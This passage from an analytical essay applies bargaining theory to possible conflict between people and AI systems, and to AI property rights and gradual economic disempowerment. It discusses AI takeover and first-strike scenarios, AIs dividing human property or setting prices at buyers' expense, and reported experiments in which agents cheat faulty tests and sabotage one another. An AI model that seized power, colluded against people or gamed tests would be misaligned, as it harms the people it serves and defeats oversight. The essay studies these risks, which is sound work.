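Suppose the AI side correctly puts its chance of winning at 95 percent, while people put it at 50 percent. War would cost the AI side 0.03 and people 0.10. The AI side therefore demands at least 0.92, but people will concede no more than 0.60. A deal requires the gap between the two estimates to be smaller than the combined costs of war, and here the gap is 0.45 while the costs total only 0.13. If people expected war to cost them 0.45, they would concede up to 0.95 despite their mistaken optimism, and the two sides could agree.

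The better-informed side may not correct the other's mistake, and Fearon uses the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan to show why. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe mere announcements about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan.

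The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that such failures are especially likely between people and AI systems. An AI system's test scores do not translate into a chance of victory, and the two sides have no earlier war to learn from. They may use weapons with no track record and make decisions at very different speeds, and the AI systems may behave unpredictably in situations their training did not cover. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI system could ever be an independent party they have to negotiate with.

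Goldstein's model assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, but people who can't imagine an AI opponent are making an ordinary error of judgement. By Fearon's strict standard, two rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, so only hidden information can make them disagree. The error therefore fits the model imperfectly, but this doesn't undermine the forecast, because people have started wars through overconfidence before and could do so again.

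Disagreement about who would win matters most while the outcome is in doubt. An AI coalition that could disable a country's power grid in an afternoon could demonstrate its strength to people and lose little by giving up the surprise. Goldstein's paper deals with AI systems of roughly human-level power and explicitly sets aside much stronger ones. In a contest as unequal as one between people and ants, the stronger party loses almost nothing by fighting, and bargaining models are of little use. Goldstein therefore gives us reasons to fear a war while AI systems are becoming far stronger than people. After that, people may know exactly how weak they are and get a correspondingly small share.

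### Promises that a stronger party would break

Two sides can also agree completely about their chances of winning and still fight, because one of them can't be trusted to keep a deal. Powell traces several kinds of this commitment problem to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

Suppose people would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 percent chance from next year on, because AI systems are improving quickly, and that a war would permanently destroy 20 percent of what is at stake. If people fight now, they can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original stake each year. If they wait, the AI side could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from a war, so people could keep at most 0.36. The AI side could offer them the whole stake for the current year, which is 0.52 more than they would get by fighting. But in every later year they would get at least 0.12 less than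 fighting would have given them, and within five years they would be worse off overall.

A promise to go on giving people 0.48 would solve the problem, and both sides would prefer that to war. But next year the AI side would be strong enough to break the promise, and people know it. In Powell's model, a patient party in decline fights if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the drop in its chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the stake that a war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. If the war destroyed 30 percent, the left side would be 0.28, and people would be better off waiting.

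The attacker in this example is humanity. Fearon points out that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing power, although Fearon doubts that it would have caused the war by itself. People who foresee their own peaceful exclusion have the same motive to fight while they can, and the more convincing the forecast, the stronger the motive. Goldstein notes that AI systems might anticipate this and attack first.

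Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts in power: AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain an ability suddenly, and they may increasingly improve themselves. Goldstein therefore proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities, and Fearon likewise observes that a rising state may avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. This remedy is harder to use in a balance among many AI systems. A single dominant AI could slow its own growth to reassure people, but one of twenty rivals that did the same would fall behind the other nineteen. All twenty would have to slow down together, and each would need a way to check that the others were doing so.

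Some deals shift power between the two sides. Goldstein discusses an off-switch that people could use to stop an AI system, which would weaken the AI systems, and a right for AI systems to improve themselves, which would strengthen them. Whichever side gives way has less to bargain with next time. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands. The Finns refused, and war followed. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons they refused was that they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more.

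A series of small concessions can shift power without a war. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which two states bargain over territory and whoever holds more of it is more likely to win a war. One state keeps asking for a little more territory, each time just enough to leave the other indifferent between giving way and fighting. The other gives way, becomes weaker and soon faces another request. As long as each concession changes the chance of victory only slightly, the states never fight. People could give up almost everything to AI systems in this way without ever reaching a point at which war was the better choice, though this would be gradual conquest if the AI systems backed each request with a threat of force.

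War breaks out in that model if a concession causes a sudden jump in power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. Powell finds that even a small jump can be enough if the state making the demands also dictates the terms. If the other state dictates them, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, that is 25 percentage points. AI systems would probably both make the demands and dictate the terms, so a sudden gain in their ability, or a demand to give up the last off-switch, could end a long period of peaceful human concessions.

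An advantage in striking first can have the same effect. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the AI side would win with probability 0.98 if it struck first, but only 0.70 if people began by shutting down its data centres. No peaceful division would then be safe from a surprise attack unless the combined costs of war exceeded 0.98 − 0.70 = 0.28. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, since even the leaders of 1914, who believed strongly in striking first, had lived in peace for years with the same weapons.

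Powell adds a reason for war that doesn't depend on shifting power. Peace may require a party to keep up its defences forever, which can cost more than a single war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that if the United States had to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely, the cost "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. An AI coalition spending 2 units a year to guard against people would recover the cost of a 10-unit war in five years. People therefore gain by remaining a threat if this makes war more expensive, but not if it mainly makes peace more expensive.

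### When property is worth more than people

The economist Garett Jones has suggested that today's great differences in power should reassure us. The United States could defeat Mexico but trades with it instead, and something even more powerful would probably do the same. *AGI & War*, a reply to Jones, argues that AI would change what there is to steal. Today most of the value of production goes to human workers, whom a conqueror finds hard to control and easy to kill by accident. Once AI can do their work cheaply, wages fall to what it costs to run an AI, and people live mainly on what they own, such as land, ores and machines, which are much easier to steal than willing labour.

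In a hypothetical example, a country's workers will produce 70 units over some period, and its land and machines will yield 30. A stronger neighbour expects to earn 15 units from trade with it. An invasion would cost 20 units and yield only the 30 from land and machines, because the workers would flee or resist. The neighbour would therefore gain 10 units from invasion, less than the 15 from trade. If AI takes over most of the work, so that workers account for 5 units and property for 95, the gain from invasion rises to 75 units (95 − 20). The invader could also run its own AI systems on the captured land, so it would not have to give up the benefits of trade for long.

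This is a good answer to Jones, but it doesn't show that there would be a war. Fearon's objection to explanations based on expected gain applies here too. If invasion is worth 75 units to the stronger side, the weaker side can offer it 76 not to invade, and both are better off than if they had fought. The rising value of property makes the required payment larger. War follows only if something prevents the payment, such as the fear that the stronger side will come back for the remaining 24.

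*AGI & War* is thus more convincing about conquest than about violence. The change it describes would start before AI could do everything, because each industry that no longer needs workers makes a territory's people a little less valuable relative to its land. The same change affects relations among AI systems, which would own most of the property. But they would also own most of the weapons, so they would lose far more by robbing each other than by robbing people.

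### The case for compromise

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, is more optimistic. He thinks AI systems can prefer to compromise even if their goals are quite unlike ours. For example, an AI system that wants as many paper clips as possible can take a job and spend its wages on them. A violent takeover might fail, and the plotters might be discovered while they were still recruiting allies. Barnett expects trade and the law to make even a very capable AI system rich without such risks. One proposal along these lines would give AI systems legal rights to own property and make contracts.

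A commenter in the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* uses Fearon to make the same case, pointing out that economists routinely treat people as having entirely different goals without concluding that they will fight. War is usually costlier and riskier than trade for parties who are well informed and able to negotiate. Different goals give two parties something to bargain over, but whether they fight depends on the costs, information and commitments discussed above.

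Barnett has also argued that even a small cost can outweigh the benefits of a takeover. As AI systems grow stronger, a takeover gets easier, but they also stand to gain less from it because they would do very well by lawful means. If peaceful growth would bring them 99 percent of everything, a takeover could add at most 1 percent, so a cost of 2 percent would deter it. The argument is sound, but it works best when people's share has already shrunk to almost nothing, so it gives people more reason to expect safety from conquest than from exclusion.

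Even if a bargain is likely, its terms may be bad for people. The most they can demand is what the AI side would lose by defeating them, and that may be far less than they need to live as they do now. Barnett has suggested that people might be well off even with a very small share, since the economy would be so much larger. If people start with nearly everything and a settlement leaves them with a thousandth, the economy has to grow a thousandfold before they are as rich as they were. That takes ten years if it doubles every year and about 26 years if it grows by 30 percent a year. People would still need food in the meantime, and the supply of some things they need, such as farmland, may not grow at all.

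Timing could make the bargain even worse. An AI system that intends to spread through space has the most use for energy and materials at the start, when it is building the equipment for everything that follows. Because the universe is expanding, each delay also puts some distant resources permanently out of its reach. The system would then be least willing to leave resources with people in the decades when people most needed them. An AI system with modest or earthbound goals would have less reason to hurry.

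People could try to increase what the AI side would lose by attacking. Suppose they built a device that would destroy 5 percent of the stake if anybody attacked them. In the third case in the table, this would raise *a* from 0.001 to 0.051, and the largest share people could keep would also rise to 0.051. This would work only if the AI side believed that the device functioned and that people would let it go off. The AI side would also have a strong reason to look for a way to disarm the device, and any deal based on it might end once the AI side succeeded. AI systems spread over many sites would be hard to threaten, perhaps even with every nuclear weapon on Earth.

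For anyone deciding how fast to develop AI, the relevant comparison is between the likely settlement and life without such AI systems. If an AI system already exists, it is good news that it would rather offer people a small share than fight them, but that preference is a weak reason to build one.

### Wars between AI systems

AI systems that leave people alone may still fight each other. *The polarity problem* warns that people could become civilian casualties of such a conflict, even if many of the systems shared human goals. A long war that nobody could win would be especially dangerous.

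In Fearon's model, the parties weigh only the costs they bear themselves. Suppose a war would cost each of two AI systems 2 percent of what they are fighting over, but would also poison the farmland on which a billion people depend. The systems' combined costs leave only a 4 percent margin in which to find a deal, and a modest disagreement about who would win could eliminate it. Because the systems ignore the loss of the farmland, the harm to people would come from neglect rather than conquest. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) makes a related distinction between conflicts that AI systems may fail to avoid despite the cost by their own standards and conflicts that are terrible by human standards but may not be costly by theirs.

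Conflict would remain a danger even if AI systems obeyed people. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that AI systems which try to do what their operators intend may still end up in conflicts the operators would never have approved, for example because the systems are bad at cooperating or misunderstand what their operators would want in a negotiation.

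Powell's condition suggests when AI systems in balance would be most likely to fight. If a breakthrough by one system would soon cut a rival's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and a war would destroy 20 percent of the stake, the rival does better to attack at once, because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 is more than 0.2. If the war would destroy 40 percent, the rival does better to wait. More destructive weapons can thus make a balance among AI systems more stable, as nuclear weapons may have done among states. But people would suffer more if deterrence failed, even though they had no part in the decision to rely on it.

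Human wars also tend to have limits, many of which depend on the two sides being alike. Each side spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own that could be attacked in return. Goldstein fears that these limits would be missing from a war between people and AI systems, which may have no civilians or territory to spare. People could be endangered for a similar reason in a war between two AI systems. The systems might well agree to protect things they both value, such as chip factories, but neither would have cities of its own people to protect. Goldstein also notes that data centres may stand inside human cities, so an attack on one could kill many uninvolved people.

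AI systems might avoid such wars better than states do. If they can inspect each other's code, they may be able to show how strong they are and make promises they could not later break, which would ease both problems Fearon blames for war. That would make people living near the data centres safer. But the same trust would also let AI systems agree to divide what people own without fearing that one of them will turn on the rest halfway through. The largest share people could then keep would be closer to a thousandth than to 15 percent.

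## Whether the rules AI systems keep among themselves would cover people

AI systems that trust each other could agree to divide what people own among themselves, but they could also agree to leave everybody's property alone. Strong parties that want to avoid constant fighting have to settle who owns what, and the easiest way may be to keep existing law, under which people own a great deal. If AI systems kept that law for their own benefit, people might be safe even without weapons or powerful allies.

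### Hanson's argument for shared law

Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should choose their future AI systems the way they would choose a country to retire in. A retiree would look for low prices, good company and protection from theft, and would care much less about the inhabitants' values. In his view, people will have few skills to sell once the systems are vastly more capable, so they will mainly need the systems to respect their property. In a rich enough world, their savings would buy them "a comfortable if not central place". Another of his posts, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, adds that modest savings now and secure property rights later could support many descendants.

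The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. AI systems of similar strength need rules about property and contracts, because otherwise they would keep fighting over resources.
2. People already own property under such rules.
3. If AI systems took everything from one class of owners, all other owners would be less secure.
4. AI systems would therefore leave people's property alone.

The first step is plausible as long as there is a balance of power. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that rival systems might instead merge, or jointly build a successor with a combination of their goals. There would then be no separate systems left to make rules with each other. In the online essay *The case for AI property rights*, Guive doubts that this would be so easy, because neural networks are hard to read even for the systems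 that run on them, and one party could hide a back door in a successor it helped build.

The second step is true today, but AI systems might adopt a different law. Guive expects them to inherit human law because they will probably enter the economy gradually and work alongside people for years before they can do everything. Hanson's conclusion also depends on AI systems using the same law among themselves as they use with people. The third step is meant to explain why they would.

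### Whether robbing people would alarm other owners

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post responding to Hanson, describes law as a promise by everyone in a large group to side with the victim whenever one party tries to dominate another. Anyone who wants to break the promise needs a majority, and each person they approach may report them. Even a successful plot puts the plotters at risk, because they now belong to a smaller group that has robbed a minority once, and any of them could be in the next minority.

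Suppose ten AI systems own 9 units each and people own 10. If the systems seize people's property and share it equally, each will have 10 units. Let *q* be the fraction of its holdings that each system then expects to lose, either to later seizures or because nervous owners invest less. The seizure pays if

10(1 − *q*) > 9,

which means that *q* must be below 10 percent. If people owned half of everything, each system would start with 5 units, and only an expected loss of at least 50 percent would deter it. If people owned 1 percent of everything, an expected loss of 1 percent would be enough. Fear of setting a precedent therefore protects people best when they have little left to take.

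Guive illustrates the third step with Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the constitution, and they would easily win a civil war. Seizing Alaska's wealth would bring every other American about $3,000. Guive thinks this doesn't happen partly because other Americans feel affection for Alaskans, but mainly because it would damage trust in property rights. Guive cites Russia between 1918 and 1921 as a warning. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops, the economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies.

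Neither example quite fits. The Bolsheviks attacked private property in general, so their failure is evidence that an economy needs secure owners, but an economy might still work without protecting every class of owner. Alaskans can vote and have relatives in other states, and no obvious feature sets them apart, so if the other states robbed them, people in Hawaii would have good reason to worry.

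The Portuguese Inquisition offers closer evidence. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), quotes the historian Pieter Emmer on how the Inquisition took the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had given these merchants credit could not recover it, and became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchants. The seizures alarmed these outsiders because they had money at stake in the victims' businesses.

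After the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and forced them off their land in the 1830s, insecurity spread only to owners who resembled them. According to Guive, other tribes found it harder to take American offers seriously, and the wars with them became worse. White landowners had no such worries. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and the winners could sell their titles like any others.

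AI systems would have reason to object to a seizure of human property if they had lent people money, or if they thought the same could happen to them. People can create the first reason by borrowing from AI systems while they still have property to offer as security.

### A line between members and outsiders

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to see people as a different kind of owner. They argue that AI systems could respect each other's property while taking people's and see no inconsistency, just as nobody who sees a farmer take a hen's eggs concludes that the farmer is a thief. The systems might also be able to inspect each other's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge each other by past behaviour.

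If they do judge by behaviour, how much they can infer from an act depends on how common such acts are. Suppose an AI system thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its neighbour would rob other AI systems, and then sees the neighbour seize a person's farm. Suppose also that any system willing to rob AI systems would have seized the farm. If only 5 percent of the systems that wouldn't rob AI systems would have seized it too, the chance that the neighbour would rob other AI systems rises to 51 percent, but if 80 percent of them would have, it rises to only 6 percent.

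Either respect or disregard for human property can therefore sustain itself. A seizure alarms AI systems that expect each other to respect human property, so few will risk one, but systems that expect each other to disregard such property learn almost nothing from a seizure. The example of the farmer and the hen shows that self-sustaining disregard is possible, but hens never owned anything under the farmer's law, whereas people would start out as owners.

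Yudkowsky and Soares address the starting point with a second comparison. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and they predict that the human inhabitants would end up with almost all the power, although nobody could say when or how. This is convincing about the decisions but less so about the property, because mice, unlike people, can't sign contracts, hire lawyers or complain. Guive also points out that a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon despite the enormous difference in sophistication. But the ice-cream seller can vote, and the judges and Amazon's shareholders are people like him, so his safety is little evidence of how owners fare when everybody who enforces the law is of another kind.

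*Might law save us from uncaring AI* defends Hanson's argument but accepts this danger. If a clear boundary separates the victims from everyone else, plotters can expect their own side to join them and can treat the robbery as a special case, which reduces the fear of being robbed next. The post therefore recommends blurring the boundary with many different kinds of AI system, mixtures of people and machines, and trade and friendship between them. It also warns strongly against separate laws for people and AI systems. Guive adds that denying AI systems any rights draws such a boundary from the start and gives them a common grievance.

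### Experiments on norms among AI agents

Experiments can test one part of the third step, which is whether AI agents that see a violation then commit violations themselves. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could report the fault, submit correct code that failed the test, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that passed.

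Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94 percent did when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks from 30 to 12 percent. Cheating also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

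These results could support either side. If violations spread so easily, an AI system that looks ahead has reason to prevent the first theft from a person. But the same tendency could lead other systems to copy the first theft that goes unpunished. Hanson's argument depends on the habit spreading from robbing people to robbing AI systems, and Vaid did not test anything like that. No agent owned property, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A teammate's cheat also showed the others how to pass the test, so some may have copied the method without regard to whether it was acceptable.

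The evidence is unclear even on how far cheating spreads between programming problems. Seventy percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes something closer to a property dispute. Three copies of the same model shared a server, and each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language. They soon began to sabotage each other. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement, but 98 percent of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. This suggests that AI systems may become good at settling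 claims with rivals that can hurt them, but the experiment did not test how they would treat a weaker party with a claim to the same server.

Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a simulated market. When the agents could talk privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The agreement benefited all the sellers at the expense of buyers, who had no part in making it.

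### Losing property under a working law

AI systems that respected property rights could still change the law in ways that left people with very little. A yearly tax of 2 percent on people's holdings would take half of their wealth in 35 years if they had no income to replace what they paid. Inflation of 10 percent a year halves the value of a fixed pension in just over seven years. A legislature could charge all landowners the same flat fee for security inspections, which an AI company could easily afford but which would bankrupt a family farm. It could also create new kinds of property, such as rights to orbits or to sunlight in space, and give them to whoever could use them first. People would keep what they already had, but most new wealth would go to others.

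None of these rules has to mention people, and AI owners could pay the taxes and fees out of their income, so these owners would have little reason to feel threatened. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* treats a statute that permits theft from one group as a breach of the law, which the majority should resist. Such a statute is easy to recognise if it names its victims, but much harder if its wording is neutral. In *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated town for testing AI agents, the constitution defines equality as "a status maintained through active contribution", and agents who produce no tangible results lose their influence over how the city allocates resources. Under this rule, pensioners would immediately lose that influence.

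English villagers lost common land through a similarly orderly process. Many had rights to graze animals or gather firewood on land they did not own. Between the early seventeenth century and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts, most of them between 1750 and 1850. These acts turned about a fifth of England into private plots. The larger landowners of a parish usually petitioned for an act, and Parliament weighed support by how much land the supporters owned rather than by how many villagers agreed. Commissioners then heard claims and divided the land. Villagers with a legal right to the common received a plot, but they had to fence it and pay part of the legal costs, and many sold. Those who had used the common only by custom often received nothing.

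Historians still disagree about how many villagers enclosure impoverished, but it clearly didn't make other owners afraid for their property. The landowners who promoted the enclosure acts kept buying and investing in land, and the law that ended common rights strengthened their property rights.

The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, were closer to Hanson's pensioners. They lived on stipends, which the national government took over in 1871. Two years later it introduced conscription, so it no longer needed them as soldiers. It then taxed the stipends, and in 1876 it replaced them with bonds that paid most samurai less. Inflation soon further reduced what those payments were worth. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the new conscript army defeated them. In the same decade that it cut the samurai's income, the government made farmers' ownership of their land more secure by giving them formal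 titles.

Both the villagers and the samurai had special claims that lawmakers could cancel without touching ordinary ownership. People would probably be safer holding the same kinds of land titles and company shares as AI systems than relying on a pension reserved for humans, because AI systems could not easily abolish those titles and shares without harming themselves. Owning them would still not protect people from a tax that only AI systems could afford.

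### Rights for AI systems

AI systems can have a stake in property law only if they can own property, and under current law they can't. Salib and Goldstein propose giving them the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, all of which companies already have. The proposal is meant to protect people, whether or not AI systems have interests that matter morally.

Their first game represents the situation under current law. People can attack by shutting down or retraining AI systems, and AI systems can attack by taking power from people. Each cell gives people's payoff first. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

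| | AI systems attack | AI systems don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **People don't attack** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If the AI systems attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If the AI systems do not attack, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The AI systems face the same choice. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

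Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade gives each side 3 units, and they can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001 units, more than it could have won by a surprise attack. Trading is then the best response to a partner who trades, although attacking is still the best response to one who attacks. Peace therefore depends on each side expecting it from the other, and Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help create this expectation.

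The calculation values a trade years from now as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just mean that more of them were needed, but this is true only if the parties are patient enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/*d*, which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 percent. That limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20 percent a year if the parties trade daily, but only about 3 percent if they trade weekly. A constant risk that trade will end has the same effect as a discount.

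The model also treats all AI systems as a single player. In a balance among twenty, each would have to consider that another might seize people's property first, which would end its trade with them. To keep that risk below 0.06 percent per trade, each of the other nineteen could have no more than about a 0.003 percent chance of seizing the property. But AI systems that profited from trade with people would have a reason to defend them. A two-player model can't show which effect would be stronger.

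Salib and Goldstein concede that their solution stops working once no mutually beneficial trade remains, and Salib repeated this in an online discussion of the article. AI systems might buy land and other resources from people, but only until they had bought what they wanted. After that, people's safety would depend on the value of their work. Salib and Goldstein argue that this work could stay valuable for longer than most people expect, even if AI systems became better at every task. In the worst case, they write, rights would only delay a conflict that would otherwise come at once.

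Delaying a conflict could be dangerous if AI systems used their new wealth to become strong enough to win it easily. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to AI systems' rights, such as a duty not to improve their own abilities without human oversight. An AI system that owns property can be fined, which gives it a reason to obey. But someone has to collect the fine, and if the AI systems in the balance are stronger than any government, the other AI systems would probably have to do it.

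Guive's version of the proposal does not depend on human work. AI systems that owned property would keep protecting human owners because they feared for their own holdings. People's safety would then depend on the third step of Hanson's argument, and therefore on whether AI systems saw them as fellow owners or as a special case. Even if the argument held, this arrangement would protect only what people still owned by then and would not replace their lost wages.

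## How people lose economic weight without being attacked

Most people live on wages, which property law does not guarantee. An employer who stops hiring or a customer who switches to a cheaper supplier takes nothing that anyone owns. People could lose most of their economic influence through a long series of such decisions, all lawful.

In the usual account of how people would lose economic weight, firms that delegate more work to AI outcompete firms that delegate less. Income then shifts from workers to the owners of AI and other capital, human spending becomes a smaller part of total demand, and producers turn to other buyers.

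### From delegation to demand

Two hypothetical wholesalers sell the same goods for 100 units. One employs people to check every order and has costs of 95. The other lets AI systems buy, price and ship without approval and has costs of 90. The second firm can cut its price to 94 and still make a profit, while the first would lose money by matching it. The first firm's managers may be right that human checks are valuable, but they can keep them only if somebody pays the extra 5 units. If unchecked AI systems make mistakes that cost the second firm more than 5 units, the first firm has the lower costs. The pressure to delegate therefore depends on how reliable AI is and who has to pay for its errors.

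Kulveit and colleagues expect AI's cost advantage over human workers to grow. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, but a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but have few such obligations for AI. People who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to learn it, so skilled workers may become scarce before AI can fully replace them.

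The second step, from wages to capital income, has not happened so far. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, although machines took over many tasks. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain that each additional machine earned less as capital accumulated, just as a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. Workers became more valuable because they had more equipment to use.

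Suppose a hundred machines earn their owners 4 units each, or 400 in total. If the number of machines doubles and there aren't enough workers to run them, earnings might fall to 1.5 units each, and the owners would receive 300. If robots can run the machines, earnings might fall only to 3 units each, and the owners would receive 600. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour measures how easily one can replace the other. Accumulating capital reduces the owners' share of income when the elasticity is below one and increases it when the elasticity is above one.

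Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour in the US economy. Albrecht agrees in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to their essay, putting most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the two well below one. (The title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated.) Trammell and Patel argue that machines able to do all human work would push the elasticity above one, but we cannot test that claim with estimates from a time when every machine needed people.

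Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. Nobody pays a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. Let *H* be the computing power needed to replicate all human work, and *Q* the computing power that machines provide. Labour's share of income is then at most

*H* / (*Q* + *H*).

Workers receive at most half of all income when *Q* equals *H*, and at most 1 percent when *Q* is 99 times *H*. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹. On these figures, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of the computers. If computing power doubled every year, computers would match the brains' capacity in 16 to 23 years. This estimate is rough because a job may take much less computing power than a whole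 brain.

Workers' share of income can fall without their wages falling. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, since they could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce now. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land and energy, it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that workers' earnings would then no longer be guaranteed, although he expects AI to increase the supply of both resources.

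The third step is a fall in people's share of spending. Consumers account for about 70 percent of US GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and most of them can spend because they earn wages. If they come to live partly on investments and benefits, they may spend more than before but still account for a much smaller part of demand, which would be relative disempowerment. A manufacturer that used to make refrigerators for kitchens may then earn more by making cooling equipment for data centres.

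Kulveit and colleagues expect uneven results. Entertainment and new medicines might become very cheap, while goods that need a lot of land, energy or raw materials become more expensive. Some suppliers of necessities might close because too few people could still pay them.

Consumer spending can be low without people having lost influence. A society that spends most of its income on power stations may be saving for later, and the people who own the power stations can eventually enjoy the results. People lose influence only if the investment never ends up serving them.

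### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which technology companies sell AI assistants that analyse a business's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, and mostly automated companies in industries such as construction, materials and utilities increasingly trade with each other. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced almost all of these companies' workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. The companies now form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

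At first people benefit from the abundant cheap goods that the web of companies sells. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they used for audits. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely appease them. Nobody can win a court case against the companies, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

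Critch's second and third versions end the same way as the first. In the second, AI replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies do. Some countries relax their rules to attract the production web, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax theirs too or lose importance.

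Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter which agents carry out its steps and recovers from disturbances. For example, when a group of friends walks to a restaurant, anyone can lead, and if one friend stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and that friend catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one member. Competition similarly sustains the production web, because a company that restores human management loses customers to the others. Critch therefore recommends weakening the competitive pressure as well as giving individual AI systems strong preferences against marginalising people.

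The fourth version comes closest to a balance among independent AI powers, because its automated organisations hold their own money. They negotiate deals for companies and keep a cut in a digital currency. Within five months they do business with almost every major company, and by the end of the first year one of them is building up to 100,000 free homes a day, which makes people reluctant to oppose it. In the second year, three organisations begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They avoid conflict by dividing the planet into three sectors, and each fortifies its own in case the others attack.

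Parts of these stories involve conflict or the prospect of it. In the fourth version, armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons, which is a threat of force. In the third, governments find that they could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war. People remain at peace with the companies partly because resistance would do too much damage.

All four versions end the same way because Critch wrote them to, so their agreement is not evidence about real economies. They are more useful for finding the step where something has to go wrong.

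### Who would receive the profits

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the story soon after Critch published it. He argued that a company serving its shareholders could also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, while still handing the proceeds to its shareholders. He asked when such a company would start using its resources against their interests. If food or oxygen were running out, its AI managers should work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories.

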